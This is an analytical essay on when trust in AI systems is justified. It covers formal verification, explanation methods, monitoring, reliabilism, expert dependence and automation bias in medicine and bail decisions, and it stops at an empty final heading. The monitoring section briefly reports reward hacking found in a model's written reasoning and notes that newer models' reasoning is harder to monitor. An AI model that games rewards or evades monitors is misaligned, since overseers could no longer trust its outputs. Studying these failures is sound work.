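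Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* considers this harder kind of case. Proving that an arbitrary piece of DNA is safe, for instance, might require simulating whole human bodies, each with about 36 trillion cells. A commenter replied that this was a straw man and that Dickson had not engaged with the specific proposal by Dalrymple and colleagues. That objection seems fair, but it leaves open how anyone would obtain a guarantee against biological harm. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by one of the proposal's authors, treats Hatfield-Dodds and Dickson as the proposal's two most substantial critics.

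Supporters have since put more emphasis on proving properties of parts of a system. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes guaranteed safety among its research areas, but observes that a guarantee covering only some modules can still reduce what people have to control themselves. It gives the example of a physicist who can write down an algorithm for steering a rocket, but not the one she uses to recognise her mother. Developers might therefore turn the steering algorithm into verified code but have to leave recognition to a neural network.

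The largest test of the idea has also changed direction. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) began its Safeguarded AI programme in 2024, partly to build agreement that developers should deploy powerful AI only behind mathematically verified "gatekeepers". The programme later stopped selecting a team to develop specialised AI for this work. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explains that general-purpose models were improving faster than he had expected, and he thought they would soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway. His leading idea for a first demonstration was to protect connections between power grids, water systems and other infrastructure with a formally verified firewall, which is much easier to specify than a harmless chatbot.

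In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan she wrote as director in May 2026, Ammann reports that ARIA moved £18 million from adapting AI models to building tools for proof. She also thinks timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. She argues that as AI agents write and check more of the proofs, trust comes to depend on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people must audit carefully. ARIA is therefore funding research on how to reveal hidden assumptions, how to help the people affected agree on acceptable risks, and how an outsider can know that a proof applies to the version of the system in use.

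Researchers might instead get AI to learn the world model. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that learn to predict their surroundings while building a simplified, symbolic version that a verifier can analyse. This could save people a lot of work, but someone would still need to know whether the learned model was good enough. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a review of the literature on learned world models, concludes that accurate prediction is not enough for safety, because errors can also enter through how the system observes, plans or carries out actions.

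### Explanation

Many AI systems are opaque, meaning people can't tell how or why the output depends on the input. Explanation methods are meant to reduce this opacity. Some provide a simpler model that behaves like the original, at least for cases similar to the one being explained. Others change the inputs and record how the output changes.

Durán and Pozzi (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, describe two methods for explaining a system's results. LIME can explain why a system predicts that a patient has flu, for example by showing that sneezing and a headache counted in favour of the prediction and the absence of fatigue counted against it. QII measures how much each input influences a result. In one example, a system classifies a 23-year-old man from Vietnam as having a low income, although he has $14,000 in capital gains. This is surprising because only 2.1% of people with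 more than $10,000 in gains are in the low-income group. QII attributes the result mainly to his marital status, family relationship and education, rather than to his ethnicity or country of origin, which an observer might have suspected.

This is useful because, if country of origin had mattered, the bank or agency using the system would have had good reason to stop using it. But a person must still decide whether marital status is an acceptable reason. Using it might be harmless in a survey of incomes and unfair in a decision about a loan, and QII would produce the same bar chart in both cases. The man's education might also be a proxy for his nationality, which an expert on the local population would be more likely to notice than someone looking only at the chart.

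Durán and Pozzi raise the more basic objection that an explanation usually comes from another algorithm, which may be biased or overlook something important. People might use a further algorithm to check it, but that one would need checking too. Durán and Pozzi call this transparency regress. In their view, people must either keep checking until they reach something they can inspect themselves, which may take too long to be useful, or take one of the explanations on trust.

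The regress is less serious for explanations that make predictions, because people can test them without needing another algorithm to explain them. If LIME attributes a flu diagnosis to sneezing, someone can delete "sneezing" from the record and see whether the diagnosis changes. People still have to decide which changes to try and how many successful predictions are enough, so explanation has the same problems as testing.

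An explanation may accurately describe how a program reached a wrong answer. For example, a program might classify a mole as cancerous because it is asymmetrical and more than six millimetres wide. Doctors look for these signs, so a patient may find the explanation convincing, but many harmless moles have them too. The doctor needs medical knowledge or a biopsy result to know whether the diagnosis is right.

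### Automated monitoring

Testers and provers do most of their work before people start using a system, while automated monitoring continues afterwards. A monitoring program records the system's inputs and outputs, compares them with what someone has defined as normal, and raises an alarm when the difference is large enough. Ammann would also use monitoring to support proofs, by checking whether observations still fit the world model. If the pump's sensors showed fluid flowing faster than the model allowed, the staff would know that the guarantee might no longer apply.

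Suppose the hospital's scan-reading software normally flags 15% of scans, and one week it flags 25%. A monitor can detect the rise immediately, which a busy radiologist might not. The software could have gone wrong, a new scanner could be producing slightly different images, or the hospital could have started taking sicker patients. If the patients are sicker, the hospital should leave the software alone. If the software began to miss clots, a monitor that counted flags might show only a small dip, because it can't count missed clots until someone finds them. To find them, the hospital would have to pay radiologists to recheck a sample of the scans the software didn't flag.

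Monitors can also look for misuse. In *AI safety is not a model property*, computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a company can judge an account more easily than a single request, because an account may contain hundreds of requests and an attack discovered later may reveal their purpose. They consider patient human analysis much better than real-time automated assessment at determining whether someone means harm.

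Companies probably need those analysts because even an accurate monitor flags mostly innocent people when criminals are rare. Suppose 100 of a service's million accounts belong to criminals, and a monitor flags 99% of criminals and 1% of everyone else. It will flag 99 criminals and about 10,000 innocent people, so only about one in a hundred flagged accounts will belong to a criminal. The company could raise the threshold to flag fewer innocent customers, but it would then miss more criminals, which is the same trade-off the hospital faces between false alarms and missed clots.

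Developers sometimes combine several monitors in the hope that one will catch what another misses. If each of two monitors misses one dangerous output in a thousand, and their mistakes are independent, both will miss only one in a million. McDermid and colleagues warn about common mode failures, in which components fail in the same way at the same time. Two AI models trained on the same data are likely to have similar limitations. If two such monitors missed exactly the same outputs, the combined rate would still be one in a thousand. Multiplying the two rates is therefore a mistake until someone has investigated how the models' failures are related.

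Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and monitors can read this too. McDermid and colleagues report that when OpenAI evaluated its o1 model, the written reasoning revealed new examples of reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing what its developers wanted. They add that it was unclear how accurately the reasoning reflected what the model was doing. The reasoning of some newer models is also harder to monitor. When a monitor finds nothing suspicious in one of these models, its log will look the same as it used to but give less reassurance.

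### Relying on a system that nobody understands

If explanation is so difficult, perhaps people can justify relying on AI without it. Most people who trust a microscope could not explain its optics. They trust it because competent people built it according to known laws, others calibrated it, and scientists have debated what it shows.

Computational reliabilism, which Durán and Formanek developed for computer simulations in *Grounds for trust* (2019), adapts the philosopher Alvin Goldman's view that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process. In Goldman's example, a good espresso from a reliable machine makes it more likely that the next one will be good, while a good espresso from a bad machine is just luck. Similarly, a scientist is justified in believing the result of a simulation if the simulation is reliable, meaning that it tends to produce true results, even if she can't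 follow every step.

Someone who relies on a computer program needs some reason to think it is reliable. Durán and Formanek identify four sources of such reasons: checks that the program solves its equations correctly and agrees with observations, agreement between different models, the track record of similar methods, and expert knowledge. They consider expert knowledge rather weak by itself, because experts can be idiosyncratic. But the other sources depend on it. Experts choose the assumptions, judge whether two models are different enough for their agreement to count as evidence, and decide what range of results is believable. In climate science, where data for checking some simulations are scarce, Durán and Formanek allow expert knowledge a larger role than validation.

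In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) extends the theory to machine learning and groups the indicators of reliability into three types. He lists expert knowledge under the second, but it plays a part in all three.

| Type of indicator | Examples | What experts contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Technical performance | Accuracy, error rates, sound handling of data, a good record for the methods used | Choosing a validation method that suits the task, and adjusting the model's settings |
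| Computer-based scientific practice | Use of established theories and concepts in the algorithm or its data | Deciding which concepts to use, such as what counts as "healthy" |
| Social construction of reliability | Debate, replication, independent testing | Criticising the results, and accepting or rejecting them |

Durán uses a notorious system from 2016 to show why he thinks the first type is insufficient. Two computer scientists, Wu and Zhang, trained a neural network on more than 1,850 identity photographs to distinguish criminals from non-criminals by their faces. It scored 0.954 on a standard measure of how well a classifier separates two groups, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. When they retrained it with random labels, it did no better than chance, so the original score was apparently more than a quirk of the training procedure. Yet who counts as a criminal depends on laws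 and social circumstances, not on facial features. Durán concludes that the score gave no reason to believe that a particular person was a criminal. A criminologist on the team might have prevented Wu and Zhang from announcing a "law of normality" for the faces of non-criminals.

Durán thinks looking inside the network would not have helped. This seems too strong, and he partly concedes this in a footnote. If an explanation had shown that the network was using the distance between people's eyes, a reader with some knowledge of crime would have had an excellent reason to ignore its output. The explanation and the expertise would have been more useful together than either alone.

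Durán and Pozzi describe a case in which the third type of indicator helped. During the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers used a system called BenevolentAI to search for existing drugs that might help patients, and it suggested baricitinib, an arthritis treatment. Other scientists warned that the drug had increased herpes infections in some groups of patients, and the researchers agreed to be cautious about recommending it for those groups. The debate made it clearer for which patients the system's suggestion was sound, although the system's ability to search the literature had not changed.

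The theory is less helpful when indicators conflict, because Durán gives no general method for weighing them and says their importance depends on context. Durán and Pozzi add that researchers rarely have all the relevant indicators, so they can give too much weight to the few they have. They share Kaminski's worry about rare but terrible failures, and find it unclear whether doctors should keep relying on a generally accurate system after it has classified a patient with cancer as healthy.

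*A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) argues that when a doctor and a system disagree, which of them is more reliable can depend on the level at which people compare them. The software might be more accurate than the average radiologist, while the radiologist on duty is more accurate than the software, at least for patients who have had clots before. So even if the more reliable one should prevail, someone has to decide which comparison fits the patient.

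Two papers from 2026 bring the theory closer to practice. *What Can Artificial Intelligence Learn from Medicine?* agrees that people can do without transparency, but focuses more on how an indicator makes a system more reliable, and treats reliability in use as a separate question. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* proposes that when a person and a system do better together than either would alone, this should count as an indicator. The three-centre clot study, in which radiologists and software did better together, would be evidence of this kind. How often such teams do better has to be tested in experiments on how people use AI advice.

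### Is safety a property of the model?

AI developers often apply these methods to the model (the trained network itself) because they control it and can examine it before release. Narayanan and Kapoor think this is usually a mistake, at least when the worry is misuse.

Narayanan and Kapoor's best example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email to trick someone into opening a harmful link or attachment. A phishing email may say only that a deadline is near and that the details are attached. Those words are harmless, and the harm is in the attachment, which the model is never given. A model could reliably refuse to write phishing emails only if it also refused to write ordinary ones. They would therefore put most defences elsewhere, such as in email scanners and lists of dangerous websites. They compare making a model that nobody can misuse to making a computer that nobody can use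 for bad things.

They allow some exceptions. They say developers should train models to refuse to make sexual images of children, because such images are wrong whatever anyone does with them, and they say the same of reproducing copyrighted text that a model has memorised. They also accept that it makes sense to study models when people rely on them for legal or medical advice. They claim only that their argument applies less strongly to accidents and bias.

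A reasonable reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that safety is sometimes a property of the model, in the sense that the model is sometimes the best place to intervene. The two positions partly address different questions. Narayanan and Kapoor mainly ask what safety consists in, and they are right that it includes the circumstances of use, while the reply concerns how to bring safety about. A bridge's safety depends on its traffic as well as its steel, but engineers may find it easier to strengthen the steel than to restrict the traffic. Similarly, a developer that releases a model for anyone to download and run privately can no longer watch how people use it, so changing the model before release may be its only chance to improve safety.

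The phishing example also depends on the model having very little context. If a criminal asks an AI agent (a system that can carry out tasks with tools) to write the email, build the fake login page and collect the passwords, the agent has most of the context that the email-writing model lacked, so training it to refuse would be more useful. But the criminal could divide the work among several agents, so email scanners would still be needed.

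McDermid and colleagues describe a similar divide between two professions. In "upstream" safety, AI developers examine what a general model can do, such as helping someone make a weapon or evading human control. In "downstream" safety, which is older, engineers examine a product in the setting where people will use it. A humanoid robot in a care home needs to limit its force when it touches frail people, while in a factory the same robot's most important protection may be a way to switch off its autonomy before maintenance staff approach.

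Upstream evaluators and engineers can draw different conclusions from the same number. Evaluators may report that attempts to get round a model's safeguards succeed tens of per cent of the time. This looks hopeless to an engineer used to one failure in a million, but McDermid and colleagues say that its importance depends on how the model is used. The figure is little cause for concern if the model only suggests names for cats, but it is alarming if the model controls a ship and someone hostile can send it instructions.

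McDermid and colleagues doubt that developers can establish a model's safety once for every later use, because of their experience with simpler components. One of them advised on an electric motor that a manufacturer could fit to each wheel of a car, to the rear axle alone, or in other combinations. Analysing the motor for every possible arrangement was more complicated than analysing one car, and a general AI model has vastly more possible uses than a motor.

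McDermid and colleagues still think downstream engineers can use upstream results to decide what to check. Developers may know, for example, that a vision model performs worse on scenes unlike its training data. Engineers who want to use a model trained on French roads in a car in Germany would then ask which German road signs differ, whether similar signs mean the same thing, and whether the car can recognise them from far enough away to stop. They would link the two kinds of work in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The developer could supply evidence about the model's weaknesses, but someone who knew the roads would have to judge which weaknesses could cause a crash.

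## Must someone be able to assess a system before trust in it is reasonable?

Test results from French roads help an engineer in Germany only if she can tell which of them matter in Germany. Kaminski, Düwell and Richter make the same point about lists of desirable properties, such as the seven requirements in the European guidelines. If a bank promises that its lending software will be fair but employs nobody who would recognise unfair lending, it can't know whether it has kept its promise.

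### The capacity approach

Kaminski, Düwell and Richter call their position the capacity approach. It has four theses, which in plain words are roughly these:

1. Trusting a system, or taking responsibility for it, is reasonable only if people can judge whether it deserves trust, which requires them to understand, at least in principle, how it works and how it affects what they value.
2. People can criticise the conditions for judging, such as doctors' lack of time to question the software, as well as the software itself.
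3. Trustworthiness unites other values, as Kaminski also argues in his own chapter, and these include people's ability to understand and change the system.
4. Being responsible for a system involves more than measuring it against agreed values. People must be able to work out which values matter in their own practice, and governance has to protect their ability to do so.

The argument for putting capacities first comes from the philosopher Christoph Hubig. Ethical theories disagree about what people ought to do, but they all assume that people can choose what to do. Whatever preserves the ability to choose is therefore worth protecting under any of them. Rights similarly depend on the means to exercise them, so a state that recognises freedom of movement but lets every road decay has not taken that right seriously enough.

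Hubig distinguishes two kinds of value that protect this ability. Option values keep alternatives open. If one company's credit-scoring model becomes the industry standard, banks may have to use it even if they know it is poor, and the company has little reason to listen to their complaints. Legacy values protect a person's ability to keep making judgements by standards that stay coherent over time. A lender that secretly scored people on their browsing history and old addresses would violate these values, because borrowers couldn't object to scoring they didn't know about.

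A system can also change people's standards or abilities while they use it. Kaminski, Düwell and Richter mention elderly-care technology that works reliably and improves its users' health. But it treats them mainly as people to be relieved of effort, so they become less able to do things for themselves. A reliability test would not detect this.

### Two kinds of opacity

The opacity that explanation methods are meant to reduce is model opacity. Pragmatic opacity means that people can't tell what a system does to the practice in which they use it. For each kind, Kaminski, Düwell and Richter separate explaining what has happened from understanding the matter well enough to predict what would happen if something were different. Credit scoring gives an example of each:

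| | Explaining | Understanding |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Identifying the factors that led to this rejection | Predicting the decision if the applicant had two children instead of three, or lived in Bonn instead of Gelsenkirchen |
| The practice | Identifying why fewer older people have applied for loans since the system arrived | Predicting what would happen to small businesses if the model weighted some factors differently |

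They think researchers have concentrated on the model and neglected the practice it is part of. A bank could publish every setting in its model without learning why older people had stopped applying. It would need to talk to them, or at least notice that they had stopped.

Their standard for understanding a model is demanding because it requires predicting how the model will respond to a small change. Engineers can trace what each part of a neural network computes and still be unable to do this. A bank can find out whether a different number of children would have changed an applicant's result by editing the number on the form and running the model again. By this standard, the bank doesn't understand the model, because nobody predicted the result. But the applicant still gets her answer, and it's hard to see why her trust should depend on whether a loan officer could have predicted it.

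### Trusting people whom one cannot check

Airline passengers seem an obvious counterexample to the first thesis. Few could assess an aircraft, yet it would be odd to call them unreasonable for boarding one.

Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, argues that people know many things without having the evidence themselves. He believes that smoking causes lung cancer, for instance, because he has good reason to believe that other people have good reasons to believe it. Scientists depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig describes a physics paper with 99 authors, whose teams measured 300,000 events to isolate the 47 they were looking for. No single physicist could have done all the work, and many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues had arrived at a given number.

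He concludes that it is sometimes irrational to think for oneself. A patient who insisted on making her own diagnosis would be relying on an afternoon's reading instead of a cardiologist's years of training. She may raise an objection, but if the cardiologist rejects it, she may have to accept that it was a bad one even if it still seems good to her.

Hardwig's argument refutes the first thesis if the thesis means that everyone who trusts a system must be able to assess it. But Hardwig also says that a chain of appeals to authority must end with somebody who has the evidence. Passengers trust the airline, which trusts a maintenance company, which trusts a mechanic. If the mechanic never looked at the engine, the chain gives nobody a good reason to trust it. So Hardwig's argument supports a weaker thesis, that somebody must be able to assess the system and must have done so.

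Even the weaker thesis needs a correction, because people can reasonably trust something that nobody has assessed. Hardwig accepts that a layperson can have good reasons to believe an expert who turns out to be a fraud. Similarly, if an airline had forged its inspection certificates, its passengers would be reasonable to board, although they would be in danger. The capacity to assess is therefore a condition of well-founded trust, but someone who has been deceived can trust reasonably without it.

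Hardwig holds that a layperson has evidence only about the expert, not about the matter itself. Almassi, in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, rejects this, though he accepts that experts depend on one another. This disagreement hardly matters to passengers, because a genuine certificate makes a safe flight more likely given what they know, whether or not philosophers count it as evidence about the engine.

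### How a novice can choose

The passengers still need a way to tell experts from frauds. Hardwig thinks they could spot only the more obvious frauds themselves. Asking other experts would help, but the passengers would then be relying on those experts too.

Goldman (2001) is more hopeful in *Experts*. A novice who lacks an expert's reasons may still have reasons to prefer that expert to a rival. Goldman discusses five kinds of evidence she could use: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, credentials, interests and track records. A hospital manager with no medical training could try all five when choosing between two diagnostic tools.

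She could begin by listening to the vendors argue. The technical points may be beyond her, but she might notice that one vendor answers every criticism and the other never does. Goldman accepts this as inconclusive evidence of expertise, and warns that a quick, smooth answer may only show good coaching. The warning applies more strongly to a chatbot, which can reply fluently to almost any objection, even when the objection is correct. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) argues that seeing a system's written reasoning encourages people to regard the system as superior and defer to it.

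Agreement is worth less than it seems if the experts copy one another. Suppose 10% of patients have a clot, and a tool flags 90% of the patients who have one and 10% of those who don't. A flag raises the probability of a clot from 10% to 50%. If a second, equally accurate tool with independent errors also flags the patient, the probability rises to 90%. If the second tool merely repeats the first one's answers, the probability stays at 50%. According to Goldman's analysis, the weight of the second opinion is the ratio

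P(second agrees | first is right) / P(second agrees | first is wrong).

For the independent tool, this ratio is 0.9/0.1, or 9. For the copy it is 1/1, which changes nothing. An adviser who repeated the first opinion only 40% of the time when it was right would also add nothing if he repeated it as often when it was wrong. Tools trained on the same data are likely to share weaknesses, so the manager would have to ask how the developers built them.

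A machine's credentials are harder to interpret than a person's. Bücker and Formánek, in their chapter of the volume by Bücker and colleagues, report that GPT-4 correctly answered more than 90% of questions from the American medical licensing exam. A human candidate with that score has usually spent years in medical school and learned much that the exam doesn't cover. Bücker and Formánek describe one such skill, which is withdrawing a diagnosis and telling a colleague which new facts prompted the change. The exam was designed for people who mostly acquire these abilities together, so the same score is weaker evidence about a program that may have acquired only some of them.

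The manager can probably find out who paid for a study more easily than whether it was sound. Goldman cites research which found that 38% of nonprofit-sponsored studies of new cancer drugs reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Companies may also have chosen more promising drugs to study, so bias need not explain the whole gap. The vendor of a diagnostic program also has financial interests, and a company may profit from a chatbot that flatters its users. In *Credible LLMs*, Löschke (2025) proposes that an AI adviser should not steer people towards a particular action, tell them what they want to hear or pretend to have expertise it lacks.

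Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of expertise, and he uses an eclipse to explain how a novice can check one. In 2000, when he was writing, only an astronomer could say whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. On that day, anyone in Santa Fe will be able to see whether the astronomer was right. If her predictions keep coming true, people who know no astronomy have good reason to think she is an expert. They can then trust her, within limits, to say who else is competent, and it becomes plausible that the students she trains are competent too.

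The hospital manager could use the same method if later treatment showed which flagged patients had clots. But the record applies only to the version of the tool that produced it. An updated version may fail at something the old one did well, so the vendor can't assume it has the same abilities.

### When nobody understands the machine

Hardwig's chain ends with a person. Koskinen (2023) argues in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science* that with opaque AI there may be no such person. As she reconstructs the usual view, scientists may rely on an instrument they don't understand if someone else understands it, takes responsibility for it and can be trusted. Many AI applications' calculations are too fast and complex for anyone to follow, so nobody can fill this role. If Koskinen is right, the weaker version of the first thesis fails for the very systems that worry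 Kaminski, Düwell and Richter.

*Of Opaque Oracles*, a reply to Koskinen, argues that scientists can rely on AlphaFold2, an opaque program that predicts the shapes of proteins, without the kind of trust she requires. *Living with Uncertainty* argues that developers can take responsibility for opaque systems, and adds that some uncertainty about conclusions is also inevitable in science done entirely by humans.

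These replies seem right about AlphaFold2, because biologists can assess its record without following its calculations, by comparing many of its predictions with protein shapes that laboratories have measured. Medicine has long worked this way. Doctors had good reason to prescribe aspirin for about seventy years before anyone could explain how it relieves pain, because they could see that it did. The first thesis is therefore too strong if understanding how a system works "in principle" means understanding its mechanism. It is more plausible if it only requires knowing when the system works and when it doesn't.

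Predictions that nobody has checked are a harder case. *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* (2025) argues that AlphaFold's untested predictions can be scientific knowledge, because a community can have such knowledge even if its members can't see why a prediction holds. In 1985, Hardwig considered a similar idea, that perhaps only the team of physicists as a whole knew their result.

### How much capacity is enough?

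Kaminski, Düwell and Richter also consider the role of organisations, which seem more likely than individuals to have the expertise to assess AI systems. But new systems appear too quickly for any central institution to judge them all. They therefore want governance to connect individuals and organisations through channels of communication and shared spaces for reflection. For example, a regulator might test a lending model, and borrowers might tell the regulator about effects the test missed.

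The introduction to the volume by Bücker and colleagues suggests how people could divide the work of assessing a system. A voter must be able to compare the parties and reach the polling station on the right day, but she can leave the counting rules to the electoral authorities. A driver needs to drive responsibly but can leave the engine to a mechanic. In credit scoring, a borrower would need to know that the bank had scored her, roughly why, and how to object. A loan officer would need to know which applicants the score was likely to misjudge. Someone at the bank or the regulator would need to be able to test the model.

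*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* says people should sufficiently understand what a system does and what it can't do, which is a useful standard for a single task. Someone can reasonably rely on a chatbot to organise her notes without knowing how it arranges the words, if she knows that it won't check whether the notes are true or notice that an important paper is missing.

A system can make assessment easier or harder. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) draws on the philosopher Edward Craig's idea that a good informant must be competent and show some detectable sign of it. A medical chatbot that sounded equally confident about common colds and rare tropical diseases might be right most of the time, but a patient would have no sign of when to be careful.

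How much a person needs to know also depends on what she should do with the advice. Hardwig's patient sets her own opinion aside and accepts the cardiologist's. Löschke thinks people should treat AI advice as one reason among others, because he sees no other way to keep meaningful human control. That requires more of the patient, who must have other reasons and be able to weigh them. It may be sensible to expect this of a radiologist, but hardly of her patient. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) treats authority as relative to the person, so a system could be an authority for the patient without being one for the radiologist.

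Appealing to organisations defends the first thesis against the example of airline passengers. But if an organisation's capacity to assess a system can consist of running tests and keeping records of failures, someone who favours technical measures can accept the thesis and still spend the entire budget on tests. The thesis is then hard to deny, and it gives a hospital much less guidance than it seemed to.

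The second thesis is easier to defend, because a model could pass every accuracy test even when staff have no time to judge, a whole industry depends on one supplier, or borrowers do not know they have been scored. Pragmatic opacity also adds something new, because someone has to notice that older people have stopped applying for loans before anyone would think of measuring it.

### Measures need judges, and judges need measures

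Kaminski, Düwell and Richter treat the capacity to judge as prior to the properties that people judge. A supporter of technical measures can reply that nobody should take a judge's competence for granted either. The two demands lead to a regress, which is easy to see in the case of the clot-finding tool:

1. The hospital trusts the tool because it has a low error rate.
2. The testers calculated that rate by comparing the tool's answers with those of expert radiologists, so it is only as good as the radiologists.
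3. The testers trusted the radiologists because of their track record.
4. A track record is also an error rate, and somebody had to decide which of the radiologists' past diagnoses were mistakes.

Durán's computational reliabilism doesn't escape the regress, since it counts the competence of experts among its reasons for thinking an algorithm reliable.

Goldman says that scientists often use their own opinions about a subject to decide how much authority a colleague deserves. A radiologist who assessed the tool this way would count every disagreement as the tool's mistake, and so could never discover that it was better than he was. In the 2023 batch analysis, it took a careful second reading of the scans to show that the radiologists on duty had missed more clots than the algorithm.

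An error rate is not enough on its own, because the answers the testers compared the tool's results with may be wrong. If the experts who marked up the scans all overlooked the same kind of small clot, a tool that found it would get a worse score for doing so.

Goldman's eclipse example suggests a better stopping point. Seeing the sky go dark at midday is both a simple judgement and a crude measurement, and no expert needs to vouch for it. Doctors have similar evidence when a patient recovers or dies, although they may need an expert to say why. People can use such events to find out which experts' predictions to trust, let those experts design better instruments, and then use the instruments to correct the experts.

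Thermometers developed in roughly this way. People first had to judge by touch that boiling water was hotter than ice, or they could not have known that the instrument measured heat. Later they learned from the thermometer that a deep cellar, which feels cool in summer and warm in winter, stays at nearly the same temperature all year. Having relied on touch to check the thermometer was no reason to keep trusting touch about the cellar.

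On questions of accuracy, then, neither human judgement nor measurement takes priority. Someone must decide what to measure, but the results may then show that this person is a poor judge. A hospital with excellent radiologists but no record of what happened to their patients should start keeping one. If it already has detailed records that nobody has time to read, it would do better to give someone time to read them.

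Credit scoring is harder to assess because the events that could settle a question may never happen. A bank learns whether the people it lent to repaid their loans, but not whether the people it rejected would have, unless it lends to some of them as an experiment. No future event will show whether it was fair to count a missed payment against a man who was in hospital when it was due. The bank can count how many applicants like him it rejects, but people will have to decide by argument whether rejecting them is wrong.

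## How well do people judge the output of the systems they oversee?

A hospital that has radiologists check its software's readings of scans needs to know how often they notice the software's mistakes and how often they overrule it when it is right. Psychologists were studying a version of this question long before software could read scans.

### Experts against formulas

In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl compared two ways of predicting what people will do, such as whether a student will pass a course or a prisoner will break parole. A clinician can study the person's file, perhaps interview them, and form an opinion, or a clerk can put a few facts from the file into a formula derived from past cases. Meehl found about twenty studies comparing the two, and in nearly all of them the formula did at least as well as the clinician.

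*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) compared experts' predictions with those of formulas across 136 studies. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. They were clearly more accurate in a third to a half of the studies, depending on how one counts, while the experts were clearly more accurate in 6% to 16%. In the rest, the two were about equally accurate, which still favours the formula if it costs less than the expert. Part of the formula's advantage is that it gives the same answer to the same file every time.

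Meehl also described a case in which a person should overrule the formula. Suppose it gives a man a 90% chance of going to the cinema tonight, but his friend knows that he broke his leg this morning. Nobody can build every such fact into a formula, because rare events leave too few past cases to learn from.

People who are free to override a formula tend to see too many cases as exceptions. A parole officer may think that a prisoner's firm handshake is useful evidence that the formula leaves out, and she may be wrong. Her overrides will improve on the formula only if she often has relevant information that it lacks, and can distinguish that information from misleading impressions like the handshake.

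### Judges who overrule a bail algorithm

Bail judges in some American courts routinely face Meehl's problem. An algorithm estimates the risk that a defendant will miss a court date or commit another offence if released, and recommends release or detention. The judge makes the decision and may have information that the algorithm does not use.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, 2023) tested whether it helped when judges in a large mid-Atlantic city overrode an algorithm's recommendations. A strict judge will see less misconduct than a lenient one just by releasing fewer people, so they compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80 of every 100 defendants, for example, they compared the judge's results with what would have happened if the court had released the 80 with the lowest risk scores.

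Some of those 80 would be people the judge had detained, who had no chance to miss a court date. Angelova and colleagues worked around this by relying on the court's more or less random assignment of cases to judges. Lenient judges released some of the kinds of defendant whom strict judges detained, so the researchers could see how such people behaved when released. They then extrapolated to the defendants whom hardly any judge released.

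The judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points on average, an increase of 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% beat it. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done better by flipping a coin to choose whom to override.

The skilled judges would be hard to identify by watching them work. They overrode the algorithm about as often as the less skilled judges and for similar-looking defendants, and they had similar experience and politics, although fewer of them had worked in law enforcement. They seem to have differed in how they used information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the skilled judges put more weight on defendants' mental health, drug problems and finances, while the less skilled put more on demographic factors such as race. The less skilled judges were also more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in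 which somebody else had been arrested for violence while on release, although that arrest was not useful evidence about the defendants before them.

Judges may follow an algorithm's recommendation without believing it is right. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright studied bail judges who received recommendations in some cases but not in others. Recommending leniency increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. Albright suggests that recommendations change the consequences a judge faces for a decision. If a defendant commits a crime after release, the judge presumably has a better defence when the algorithm recommended leniency. If so, a judge's agreement with the algorithm is poor evidence that she checked it.

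### When the advice is wrong

Research on automation bias began in aviation and later spread to medicine. *Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2012) reviewed the evidence and, pooling the studies that allowed it, found that wrong advice from a computer raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%. This review is probably the source of the World Economic Forum article's figure of "about a quarter". The increase is relative, so a doctor who would have been wrong in 20 cases out of 100 would be wrong in about 25.

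The effect can be much larger. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. The radiologists believed a new AI product was suggesting the ratings, but the researchers had written the suggestions. The first 10 were correct, to build confidence in the product, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

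| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped a good deal, but even the most experienced radiologists misrated more than half of the mammograms that came with wrong suggestions. A real product would not give wrong suggestions for 12 of 40 mammograms right after a perfect start, so the figures do not predict how often radiologists make mistakes in practice. But they show that wrong suggestions can mislead radiologists who are able to rate four in five mammograms correctly.

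Language models might make this worse, because they can defend a wrong diagnosis in confident, fluent prose. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan between June and August 2025. The doctors had all been trained in AI and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT. According to AI-Rx, a healthcare newsletter, they worked through six cases. One group got suggestions without errors, and the other got suggestions with deliberate errors in three of the cases. The doctors who got the errors scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for the other group.

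That gap probably understates how much harm an error did. If both groups did equally well on the three cases without errors, scores on the other three would have dropped by about 23 points. AI-Rx goes too far when it attributes the loss to "AI exposure", because both groups had ChatGPT. The trial compares good advice with bad advice, so it can't show whether the doctors would have done better with no advice.

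### Are two heads better than one?

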